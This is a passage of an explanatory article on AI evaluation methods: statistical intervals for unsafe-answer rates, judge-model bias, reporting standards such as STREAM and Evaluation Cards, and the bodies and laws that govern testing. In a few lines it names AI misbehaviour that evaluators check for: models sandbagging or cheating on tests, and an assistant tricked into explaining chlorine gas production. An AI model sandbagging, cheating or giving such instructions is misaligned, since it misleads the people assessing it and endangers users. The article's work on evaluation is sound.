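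A GLMM can also show where the variation in scores comes from, which an average can't. The models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other with logical arguments to judge as valid or invalid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when repeating the same question, but their performance varied more between questions. An evaluator with money for more testing should therefore lean towards new questions for the table task and repeated trials for the logic task.

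Chemistry had the highest estimated difficulty of the GPQA-Diamond subjects for these models, and the question writers' own difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates. Other researchers have extended the approach to agents. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a statistical model of this type to 29,923 results from 54 AI models, 9 benchmarks and 13 harnesses, with a separate term for how well a given AI model and harness work together on a given benchmark.

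The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as how difficulties are distributed. NIST notes that a GLMM offers some ways to check these assumptions. Arawjo points out that such models are hard to fit to small data sets. Many auditors who test a single product with a few hundred prompts will therefore probably need a simpler method.

### One set of results, two questions

Suppose the hardware chain is considering two assistants. A tester gives both the same 400 prompts, once each, and people grade all the answers. Assistant A gives 12 unsafe answers (3%) and assistant B gives 20 (5%). Six prompts produce an unsafe answer from both.

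The auditor requires the true rate of unsafe answers, over all prompts of this kind, to be below 5%. A's measured rate of 3% is below the limit, but a system with a true rate of 5% or more could also score 3% by chance. The auditor therefore calculates an upper bound, the highest true rate that is still reasonably compatible with the results. If A's true rate were about 4.8%, it would give 12 or fewer unsafe answers only 5% of the time. So A's exact one-sided 95% upper bound is 4.8%, and A passes because this is below 5%.

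Another auditor might report a two-sided 95% interval, which splits the 5% risk of error between the two ends. Its upper end is the rate at which 12 or fewer unsafe answers would occur only 2.5% of the time. That rate is 5.2%, so A fails. A third auditor might use the normal approximation, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate, and pass A again.

| Convention | Upper limit for A | Upper limit for B |
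|---|---|---|
| Exact, one-sided 95% | 4.8% (pass) | 7.2% (fail) |
| Exact, two-sided 95% | 5.2% (fail) | 7.6% (fail) |
| Normal approximation, two-sided 95% | 4.7% (pass) | 7.1% (fail) |

The third convention is the weakest of these. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that, in simulations with 3 to 100 questions, normal-approximation intervals contained the true value less often than they should have, while Bayesian and Wilson intervals performed well. Miller recommends the normal approximation for tests with many questions, but it is still poor for A's 400 prompts because only 12 of the answers were unsafe.

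The choice between the first two conventions is a matter of policy. A one-sided bound suits an auditor who cares only about whether the rate is too high, and a two-sided interval at the same nominal level is stricter. Here, a system can give at most 12 unsafe answers under the first convention and 11 under the second. A standard has to fix the convention before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, an auditor paid by the client can pick the one that gives a pass. The International Network's guide recommends that evaluators report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals, but two auditors could both follow that advice and still disagree about A.

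The standard should also state who has the burden of proof. B fails under all three conventions because the auditor requires evidence that its rate is below 5%. If the rule instead let a product pass unless the auditor could show that its rate was above 5%, B would pass too, because its exact two-sided interval runs from 3.1% to 7.6%.

A researcher looking at the same results asks whether A and B really differ in safety. The 374 prompts that both handled safely and the 6 that both failed don't help show which is safer. On the other 20 prompts, A alone failed 6 and B alone failed 14. If the assistants were equally safe, each of these disagreements would be like a fair coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 6 to 14 would happen about 12% of the time. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the researcher has not established a difference.

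So under the one-sided convention A passes and B fails, although the results don't establish that A is safer than B. This can happen because the auditor compares each assistant with a fixed limit, and two similar systems can easily fall on either side of it. The results are only weak evidence that A is safer, but a shop manager who sees that only A has a certificate will naturally conclude that it is. The results don't show that the two are equally safe, either. An approximate 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.2 points in B's favour to 4.2 points in A's, and a split of 5 to 15 would have given a p-value of 0.04.

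### How many prompts are enough

Power is the probability that a test will detect something that is really there. An evaluator can calculate it before spending any money. In the shops' case, an assistant with a true unsafe rate of 3% would give 12 or fewer unsafe answers to 400 prompts only about 58% of the time. The auditor would therefore have more than a 40% chance of failing a product that meets the criterion. With 650 prompts, the one-sided rule allows up to 23 unsafe answers, and the same assistant would pass about 82% of the time.

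The number of prompts needed rises steeply as the true rate approaches the limit. An assistant with a true rate of 4% needs roughly 2,700 prompts to have an 80% chance of passing, while one with a rate of 2% would pass the original 400-prompt test about 94% of the time.

Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts a comparison needs, based on the size of the difference the evaluator wants to detect and how much the paired results vary. If the true rates were 3% and 5% and the assistants disagreed on 5% of prompts, as they did here, a researcher would need about 970 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Based on examples in the paper, Miller recommends that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions.

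An evaluator needs fewer questions if both systems answer the same ones. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so the difference between their scores varies less than it would with two separate sets. In the shops' example, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 1.4 points to 1.1. Repeated trials also reduce the standard error. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, two models typically have to differ by 11 points before an unpaired comparison is significant, but only by 2 to 4 points if the evaluator pairs the results and averages many answers to each question.

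There is also a limit to how much extra trials can reduce the smallest detectable difference. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one trial to ten reduces it from about 13 points to under 8. By Miller's formula, unlimited trials would reduce it only to about 6.6 points, so an evaluator who needs to detect a gap of 3 points needs more questions.

### When the grader is an AI model

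In the example above, people graded all 800 answers. Most evaluators would give that job to a language model, which also makes mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that these mistakes can bias the score. If a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, a model that is right 50% of the time will score 60%, and one that is right 95% of the time will score 87%. Adding more questions would make these scores more precise but would not correct the bias.

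An auditor has to move the pass mark to allow for this. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, treat certification as a test of whether the failure rate is below a limit, and derive the equivalent limit for an imperfect grader:

adjusted limit = F + (C − F) × original limit

C is the share of unsafe answers that the grader catches, and F is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. If the grader catches 90% and wrongly flags 2%, the 5% limit on unsafe answers becomes a 6.4% limit on flagged answers. If it catches 60% and never flags a safe answer, the limit becomes 3%. If the second grader had flagged 12 of A's answers, the best estimate would be that 20 were unsafe, the same number that people found in B's.

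The auditor has to estimate C and F from answers that people have also graded, but a good product gives few unsafe answers. At a rate of 3%, a person would have to read about 170 answers to find five unsafe ones. Feng and colleagues' method lowers the pass mark to cover this uncertainty. If the grader caught 3 of 5 known unsafe answers and wrongly flagged none of the safe ones, a system could have at most 2 flagged answers in 400 and still pass. If the grader caught 60 of 100, the limit would be 6. These counts are rough because the formula relies on a normal approximation, but they show how much harder a small sample of human grades can make it for a company to get a certificate.

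Lee and colleagues suggest choosing the human-graded sample so that it contains more of the kind of answer the evaluator most needs. For example, an auditor could collect unsafe answers from other assistants. This works only if the grader makes the same errors regardless of which assistant wrote the answer.

That condition matters even more to researchers. If a grader has the same error rates for both systems, it shrinks the gap between them but leaves the better one ahead. In the first example above, a true gap of 45 points became 27. If the error rates differ, the order can change. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two small models on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. On a scale of grader quality where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, one grader scored 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. A comparison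 that used one shared correction for both models put the wrong one ahead with high confidence. Fiedler recommends checking the grader separately on each system, which removes much of the saving in human labour.

Arawjo's simulations show that high agreement with people is not enough to justify using an AI grader, though evaluators often defend graders this way. For ratings on a scale, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers conventionally describe as almost perfect. For yes-or-no grades, higher agreement did reduce the risk, but with a strongly biased grader and an agreement score of 0.81, about 37% of tests still found a false difference, when the intended rate was 5%. A grader can agree with people on nearly every answer and still slightly favour longer answers, for example, and in a large sample that slight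 preference will produce a statistically significant difference.

Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference. In the simplest form of this method, the evaluator takes the AI grader's average over all the answers, then adjusts it by the average difference between human and AI grades on a random subset. The Network's guide mentions this as an option, whereas Arawjo considers a correction mandatory however closely the human and AI grades seem to agree. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades for each system, on answers not used to tune the grader. By Arawjo's formula, 50 human grades combined with 1,000 from a moderately good AI grader (with a squared correlation of 0.4) give an estimate about as precise as 81 human grades would.

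The choice of grader also adds uncertainty. Messing had three AI models grade 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and found that differences between graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Disagreements over particular answers accounted for another 16.7%, and the wording of the grading prompt for less than 0.5%. Using three graders and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but cost nine times as much. The sample is small, and MLCommons, which produces AILuminate, paid for the work, though the result is unfavorable to the benchmark. Human grades are still needed even when several graders are averaged, because graders that all miss the same kind of unsafe answer will agree with one another.

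## Reporting results so that others can use them

When an auditor tells the hardware chain only that its assistant gave unsafe answers to 3% of prompts, the chain doesn't know how many prompts the auditor used, who graded the answers or whether the filter was on. If a researcher later runs a similar test and gets 6%, nobody can say whether the assistant has got worse or the two tests were different.

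OpenAI's playbook for third-party evaluations lists six things that a report should disclose, as far as security and confidentiality allow. The first three are the claim, the tasks (in enough detail to show what skill or failure the test covers), and the system, including its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards. The other three are the budget (in attempts, tokens, time and money), the elicitation methods, and the validity checks, including how any confirmed cheating or refusals affected the score.

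The list leaves out statistical uncertainty and the evaluator's relationship with the developer. ISED, the Canadian department, includes both in its minimum contents for a report. It gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. A second model with 87 right answers may be no better. To check this with a paired comparison, like the earlier one between the two assistants, a reader needs the result for each question, which ISED's minimum does not include. The evaluator's relationship with the developer matters because readers will give a score less weight if the developer paid for the test or could have blocked its publication.

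### STREAM

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a much more detailed standard for a narrow subject in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It has 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They wrote it for model reports, the documents that developers publish alongside new models, and consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

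| Group | Criteria | What the report should give |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger in question, the scores that would show a capability is present or absent, a sample question |
| Construction and grading | 9 | Number and format of questions, source of the answer key, how people or AI models graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | Version tested, active safeguards, prompts, tools and limits |
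| Performance | 3 | Main scores, uncertainty and number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baselines | 5 | Human scores and how the evaluator obtained them, or the reason there are none |
| Interpretation | 5 | Conclusion about risk, evidence that would have changed it, time that staff had to study the results before release |

Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and further requirements for a full point. For example, a report earns half a point for giving a 95% confidence interval, and a full point if it also states the number of runs and labels the figures clearly. The grader scores each test in the model report separately, except on interpretation, which can cover all the tests at once. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and AI graders, so a typical test doesn't need all 28.

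McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. This seems right, because a report could get a high total score without identifying the version tested. They also count only what is in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to three model reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.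 All three companies failed to meet the same seven criteria. No report included a sample question, fully described elicitation, or stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

The companies published these reports before STREAM existed, and reporting may well have improved since. The three graders had helped write the standard, but they let the companies' safety teams challenge the grades before finalising them. The comparison still revealed a case where the choice of test format hid a real difference between models.

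The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, asks models to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a format with one correct option per question, and both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format that requires finding every correct option, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier format may have been saturated. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation on the format. But a reader who didn't know how the format could affect the scores would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

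Reed and colleagues also added human expert scores to Google's results, which Google had compared only with those of other Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But the experts had taken the virology test in the harder format and Gemini in the easier one, so the comparison on that test favors Gemini. Reports therefore need to document baselines as thoroughly as the model scores they are compared with.

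### Evaluation Cards

Applying STREAM takes people with time to read long documents. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, describe software that collects public results and checks what is missing from them. They took 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation practice, drew up a reporting schema and refined the system through interviews with 12 practitioners (10 according to the abstract). The software checks 28 fields of the schema. In June 2026 it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results, and showed four signals:

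- Reproducibility: whether the record has the settings needed to run the test again. The minimum is the temperature and the maximum length of the output, with further items for agents.
- Completeness: how many of the 28 fields have an entry for that benchmark.
- Provenance: whether the score comes from the developer or someone else, and what risks the benchmark carries.
- Comparability: whether scores for the same model and benchmark differ by more than 5% between set-ups or organisations.

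Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the evaluation. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them on average. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the threshold in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%). The median benchmark had three of 28 fields filled in (10.7%).

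The low median completeness mostly reflects missing benchmark cards, which are descriptions that software compiles from papers and repositories. Only 211 of the project's 635 benchmarks had a matching card. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a card were 93% complete and the others 11%. A setting may also be blank because nobody copied it into the record, even though the evaluator published it elsewhere.

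The disagreement figure probably overstates real conflict. The threshold doesn't account for chance, which alone can make two runs of a short test differ by 5%. The software also has to recognise the same benchmark under different names, and in a manual check it was right 77.4% of the time. In one flagged case, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different ones.

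In November 2026 the project's live site, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, showed that 78% of 134,652 combinations had at least one undisclosed setting and that divergence between parties was 21%. These figures aren't good evidence that reporting has improved since June, because the collection has grown and the Coalition now checks eight items, some of which apply only to certain kinds of test.

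### How the three lists compare

| Item | Playbook | STREAM | Evaluation Cards (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Comparison, capability or safeguards | Capability, threat and deciding scores | Benchmark's goals and intended uses |
| Tasks | Skills or failures tested | Number, format and a sample | Benchmark, subset and metric |
| System | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness, safeguards | Exact version, tools, harness, safeguards | Model, and harness for agents |
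| Budget | Attempts, tokens, time, cost | Limits, for full credit | Output length, and limits for agents |
| Elicitation | Methods, and how well they fit the claim | Methods in detail, with prompts if possible | Temperature |
| Validity checks | Cheating, contamination, refusals, sandbagging, awareness of the test | Refusals and accuracy of graders | Contamination, in free text only |
| Uncertainty | Not listed | Interval or similar, and number of runs | Ignored when comparing scores |
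| Evaluator's role | Not listed | Affiliations of graders and of those who wrote the answer key | Developer, third party or collaboration |

An auditor could not safely rely on just one of these lists. A report could satisfy STREAM without mentioning whether the questions were in the model's training data, and a report that follows the playbook could omit error bars. The lists would be easy to combine in principle, since their items don't conflict, but the reports would be longer, and McCaslin and colleagues tried to avoid asking for much more work than a rigorous evaluation already involves.

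McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that full disclosure doesn't make a test good. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present a high completeness score as proof of a good test, so Evaluation Cards has no grades or pass marks.

### One incomplete record

Reuel and colleagues reproduce the record of a real result. In April 2026 Writer, a company that sells AI systems to businesses, tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions. The model scored 84.3%. The record gives the date, the model's name, the harness and its version, the copy of the questions that Writer used, and a label identifying Writer as a third party, but the space for the model's settings is empty.

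GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and 167 correct answers would produce exactly this score. If Writer asked each question once, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 79% to 89%. The record doesn't include the number of attempts, so this interval is partly a guess.

Suppose a tutoring company has built a product on the model, and a school will buy the product only if it can answer at least 80% of questions like these. An auditor can't rely on Writer's score to determine whether the product meets that threshold, because the interval extends below 80% and Writer tested the model on its own server, without the tutoring company's instructions and filters. GPQA's questions have also been public since 2023, and the record lists no check for contamination. Writer supplied the third-party label itself, and the label doesn't rule out a conflict of interest, since Writer also develops language models.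 The missing temperature hardly matters to the auditor, who has to test the finished product with the company's own settings.

The missing settings are the main problem for a researcher who wants to repeat the result. Kimi K2 Thinking reasons at length before it answers, so a low output limit could cut it off and turn a right answer into a wrong one. The researcher also needs the temperature, the prompt and the number of attempts. Without this information, a second score of 76% could be due to a mistake by Writer, a lower limit in the researcher's test, or chance. The researcher doesn't need the school's threshold or the product's filters. Writer's commercial interests also matter less, because repeating the test is a check on them.

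If Writer had filled in the temperature and the output limit, the record would have passed the June 2026 reproducibility check even though it lacked the prompt.

### What to withhold, and from whom

ISED recommends that evaluators be as open as possible by default, with exceptions for dangerous test questions, methods of attack, and test sets that could end up in training data. An evaluator who withholds dangerous questions should still explain how the team wrote and validated them, and may be able to publish harmless imitations. To guard against contamination, ISED proposes keeping part of every benchmark private. If a model does much better on the public part than on the private part, it was probably trained on the public questions. ISED doesn't specify how much to hold back but says it will probably be a large share, because developers can generate new training material from whatever is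 public.

ISED's exceptions do not include trade secrets. However, OpenAI makes its list subject to confidentiality, and McCaslin and colleagues tried not to require disclosure of proprietary methods. Commercial secrecy is a poor reason to withhold information from an auditor, who can sign a confidentiality agreement, but such an agreement may be useless to a researcher who needs to publish.

One way to handle these conflicts is to write different versions of a report for different readers. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends that the public version give the research question, the models tested, the general method, the main findings and the limitations. Government agencies, other developers and trusted researchers would also get the detailed methods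 and the full account of the threat. Specific vulnerabilities would go only to those who need to act on them, such as the developer. ISED suggests a similar division between the public, trusted actors and developers.

In March 2025, the Forum advised that the public version of a report include one sample question from each benchmark, with dangerous details removed. Reed and colleagues graded three model reports that Forum members published between April and June, and none included sample questions. Danger alone therefore doesn't convincingly explain the omission. The missing detail on elicitation is easier to understand because the Forum advises sharing it only with trusted readers, though it acknowledges that many experts wanted it to be public.

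Readers of the public version of a report need some assurance that the full version supports it. Under STREAM, a developer can leave out sensitive details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and the model report includes that body's statement about the details.

The same arrangement could work for the hardware shops. If a tester finds wording that gets the assistant to explain how to make chlorine gas, the software company and the auditor need that exact wording and the logs. Shoppers and other researchers could get the score, its interval, the version and safeguards tested, and a statement that the tester found a serious fault, which would let them interpret the result without being able to repeat the attack. The Forum suggests releasing the wording and logs more widely once the developer has fixed the fault, or after a set period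 such as 12 months.

The Frontier Model Forum also allows the result to affect what evaluators publish. It reports that some experts want more openness when an evaluator claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, while evaluators who find the capability may choose to publish little beyond the overall level of risk. Each practice is reasonable, but together they mean that most of the detailed public results will be reassuring, and researchers who pool them will underestimate the danger. Evaluators could reduce this bias by deciding before the test which findings they will publish whatever the outcome.

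## Who writes the standards, and what makes them binding

A rule that evaluators must decide beforehand which findings to publish would work only if somebody wrote it down and evaluators had a reason to follow it. Most of the guides and reporting lists described so far are voluntary, and the people who wrote them can't enforce them. Legislators, courts, customers and insurers can, but they seldom write test methods.

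### How a standard gets written

The oldest way to write standards is by formal consensus. ISO and IEC, the two international standards bodies, develop AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, which send experts from companies, universities and government. Each participating country has one vote. A draft passes the main ballot if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process often takes about three years, and readers usually have to buy the finished text. SC 42 produced ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, and ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against it.

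The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC work in a similar way, though larger countries' votes count for more. The European Commission has asked them for standards to support the AI Act. If the Commission lists a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Companies therefore have a strong reason to follow the standard, even though it is formally voluntary. The two bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025.

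A government agency can publish guidance without holding a vote. NIST, which includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), releases a draft, invites comments from anyone and decides what to change. The final guidance is free to read and voluntary to follow. This process can be slow. NIST still hadn't finished AI 800-2 in July 2026, when the International Network completed a guide based on its draft. The Network's members are all government bodies.

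Companies also write specifications together, for example through the Frontier Model Forum, whose advice on tiered reports the previous section described. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, launched a newer group, the Appia Foundation, on 17 June 2026. Appia plans to turn international standards into openly published criteria that an assessor can check. Its 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the testing company Nemko, the insurer Armilla AI, and large users of AI such as Mastercard and Siemens. The launch announcement lists no universities, consumer groups or government agencies as members. In it, the Linux Foundation promises neutral governance but gives no voting rules.

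Appia's main idea is that evidence should pass along the supply chain. In the hardware shops' case, the large AI developer would show that its model meets the relevant specification. The software company would reuse that evidence and assess only what it added, such as the product search and the filter. This would save a lot of repeated work. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) are much warier of reuse. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, they argue that a finding should apply only to the version, setting and users the evaluator examined, and shouldn't transfer automatically to another deployment.

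The two positions are compatible for some claims. Evidence that the rented model can identify bleach from a brand name remains useful after the software company builds a product on the model, but it doesn't show whether the product search has faults. An Appia specification would therefore need to state which claims the next company in the chain can rely on and which it has to test again.

Evaluators write standards too. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations. STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, also came from researchers rather than a standards body or a developer.

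These routes overlap, because the same organisations take part in several of them. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the company's work in SC 42, the Frontier Model Forum, Appia and six other groups, including a consortium led by NIST. It describes this work as a way to pass on what developers learn from building advanced models. The overlap also makes agreement between two standards weaker evidence than it looks. If the same engineers helped to draft both, or one group started from the other's text, both may contain the same mistake.

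### What the NIST draft leaves out

NIST's public comment period gave people outside the industry a chance to object. In *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil rights and civil society groups welcomed AI 800-2 but said the draft gives too little guidance on testing for discrimination.

The Alliance had tried out the draft by testing several language models on recommending houses to potential buyers. It looked for racial steering, which means directing people towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race. It concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come at the start, when the evaluator chooses what to measure. An evaluator who leaves out discrimination at that point can follow every later step correctly and still miss it.

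The groups want NIST to recommend two kinds of test for systems used in areas such as housing, lending and employment. A test for disparate treatment checks whether a system responds differently to identical requests from people who differ in race, sex or another legally protected characteristic. A test for disparate impact checks whether outcomes are worse for one group, even if the system never uses group membership directly. For example, a system given only a buyer's income and postcode may still reproduce old patterns of segregation.

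They also call for results broken down by group. Suppose that 80 of the 400 prompts in the earlier test of assistant A were in Spanish. Assistant A gave 12 unsafe answers in all, or 3%, and passed. If 8 of the 12 were answers to Spanish prompts, the rate would be 10% in Spanish and about 1% in English. An auditor who reported only the average would have certified a product that was far more dangerous for shoppers who wrote in Spanish. However, a rate based on 80 prompts is imprecise (the exact 95% interval runs from about 4% to 19%), so the auditor would need more Spanish prompts to measure it well.

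Some of the Alliance's advice came from problems with its own test. Manual checks of the raw data revealed invented answers and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed. The Alliance also worried that it would be unable to repeat the test if a provider withdrew the AI model used as a grader, a risk it thought might arise, so it advises evaluators to plan for replacing the grader. Auditors who repeat a test every year and researchers who track models over time would both need such a plan.

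Other requests fit the document less well. The groups ask NIST to require monitoring after release and to make some tests mandatory, but voluntary guidance on benchmarks can't compel anyone to do either. The draft already lets evaluators choose to measure discrimination, but people who work from a checklist tend to do what is on it. The groups point out that developers often treat evaluation frameworks as targets, so harms that a framework omits may get less attention when companies improve their models. They also want NIST to involve legal and compliance staff in designing tests, since the draft addresses technical staff. Until NIST publishes a final version, nobody outside the agency can tell how much of this it accepted.

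### Who designs a joint test and who runs it

People who submit comment letters can influence a standard's text, but they don't write it. Taking part in a shared evaluation doesn't necessarily give an organisation much control either. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, and three joint tests in which the Network's member institutes evaluated the same models.

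For each project, the researchers looked at who had design authority (deciding what to test and how to score it) and who had infrastructure authority (controlling the computers, data, money and access to models). Three people coded every case separately and then settled their disagreements.

African teams led the design of eight of the twelve projects but fully controlled the resources in only two. Those two were a speech recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda and SAfriSenti, a South African project on detecting sentiment in text. They were also the only projects the researchers rated as highly independent. Several others depended on free credits from technology companies. IrokoBench, a benchmark for African languages, used five short-term sources of computing, each of which required a separate application. Once credits like these expire, a team may be unable to test the next model.

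Researchers in Barcelona tested fetal ultrasound software on scans from hospitals in five African countries. Ten clinicians and researchers from African institutions were co-authors, but they were credited only with collecting images, and none of them designed the evaluation or analysed the results. The tests ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, so more computing power alone wouldn't have given them a larger role.

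Adan and colleagues acknowledge that resources and independence are linked partly by definition. They count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence, so a team without resources could never score highly. The more informative result is that leading the design was never enough by itself to raise a project above partial independence. This pattern is tentative and worth checking elsewhere, because the study covered only twelve projects, chosen because they had left good public records.

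The joint tests had a similar division of work, even though most of the members are rich countries. In all three, the institutes that led the test also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. In the multilingual exercise of early 2025, Singapore's institute ran the tests in ten languages on its own platform, wrote the guide for human graders and led the analysis. The participating institutes discussed which harms to cover. Kenya's institute graded the answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language.

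Kenya had a bigger part in the next exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025. It built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and only one other institute outside the leadership contributed new tasks. But a lead institute ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with its own instruments, while Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office all ran tests or variations themselves. Kenya and Canada were the only members with no record of running a model in any of the three exercises, so national wealth doesn't fully explain which members ran models. The reports may omit some work, and it isn't clear from them whether Kenya and Canada wanted a different role.

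The agent exercise shows why control of scoring matters. The automatic graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice bad grading in Kiswahili, but they hadn't chosen the grader and couldn't rerun the test with another one. Adan and colleagues don't claim that this arrangement caused the errors. A bad grader can come from any institute, but one that could have run the test itself would have had a much better chance of correcting the errors.

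Having one institute run everything makes scores easier to compare, because if ten institutes use ten set-ups, nobody can tell whether a difference in scores comes from the language or the software. Adan and colleagues suggest a way to keep most of this benefit while sharing control. Each participant would lead at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and would have direct access to the models. The coordinators would check automatic graders separately in each language. Scores would remain comparable within a category, and one or two institutes would no longer hold the power to define a harm.

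One complaint about AEF-1 and other minimum standards for independent evaluation is that organisations that already had the necessary infrastructure drafted most of them, and may have assumed that other evaluators have it too.

### Contracts, insurance and lawsuits

A voluntary standard can become binding through a contract. If the hardware chain's contract requires the software company to test its assistant under AI 800-2, the company has to run the tests or risk losing the sale. The Linux Foundation reports that business customers already ask for evidence of trustworthy AI in contracts and when choosing suppliers. A government department can make the same demand when it buys software, and its orders may be large enough to influence a whole market.

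A contract that only requires a supplier to "follow AI 800-2" would achieve little, though. The draft asks evaluators to make and justify many choices, and it doesn't set a number of prompts or an acceptable failure rate. The chain would have to specify both in the contract, along with who does the testing and which edition of the document applies, since NIST may change the text.

Insurers could press companies to test their products by charging more for a product that lacks evidence of testing, or by refusing to cover it. Armilla AI's chief executive gives this as a reason for joining Appia, and says shared criteria would let insurers put a price on AI risk. Armilla has a commercial interest in that outcome. Insurers would also need to know whether products that pass a test lead to fewer claims. A common specification doesn't establish that, but it could help them find out by letting them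 compare claims from products tested in the same way.

A company might also pay for a voluntary audit to have evidence it can use if it is sued. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, California's SB 813 makes an audit relevant but not decisive if it followed a standard identified under the law. Kalkar and colleagues report that Connecticut's pilot programme would likewise give companies that pass verification some "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

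### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it doesn't name any. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Independent experts led the drafting, with comments from nearly a thousand companies, academics, civil society groups and others.

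Companies choose whether to sign the Code, but they have to meet the Act's requirements either way. The Act lets those that sign use the Code to show that they comply, until a European standard covers the same duties. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Code requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its result is correct for the conditions of the test and doesn't come from a fault in the method, such as an error in the answer key. It has external validity if the result is a good guide to what the model does outside the test. A test is reproducible if someone else can repeat it with the same materials and get consistent results.

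These requirements suit auditors and researchers equally well, but they can conflict. Suppose a tester lets an agent shop on live websites. The test is realistic, which helps external validity, but the websites will have changed by the time another team tries to repeat it. Using saved copies of the sites would make the test easier to reproduce but less realistic. The Code gives examples of suitable methods, including question sets, red-teaming and simulations, and lets the developer choose among them. It sets no benchmark, number of trials or pass mark.

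Under the Code, developers should also elicit a model's capabilities properly and guard against sandbagging. A company could cite NIST's draft or the Network's guide to explain how it had done so. The guide would still be voluntary, but a regulator who doubted an evaluation could ask why the company had departed from a widely used method.

### What American laws require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large AI developers to undergo annual audits from 2028. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, Illinois is the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on these developers, after California and New York, and goes further than either by requiring an independent audit.

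The audits apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each of these companies must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with this part of the law. The auditor's work must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the law doesn't specify which ones. It also doesn't name a test method or require the auditor to test a model.

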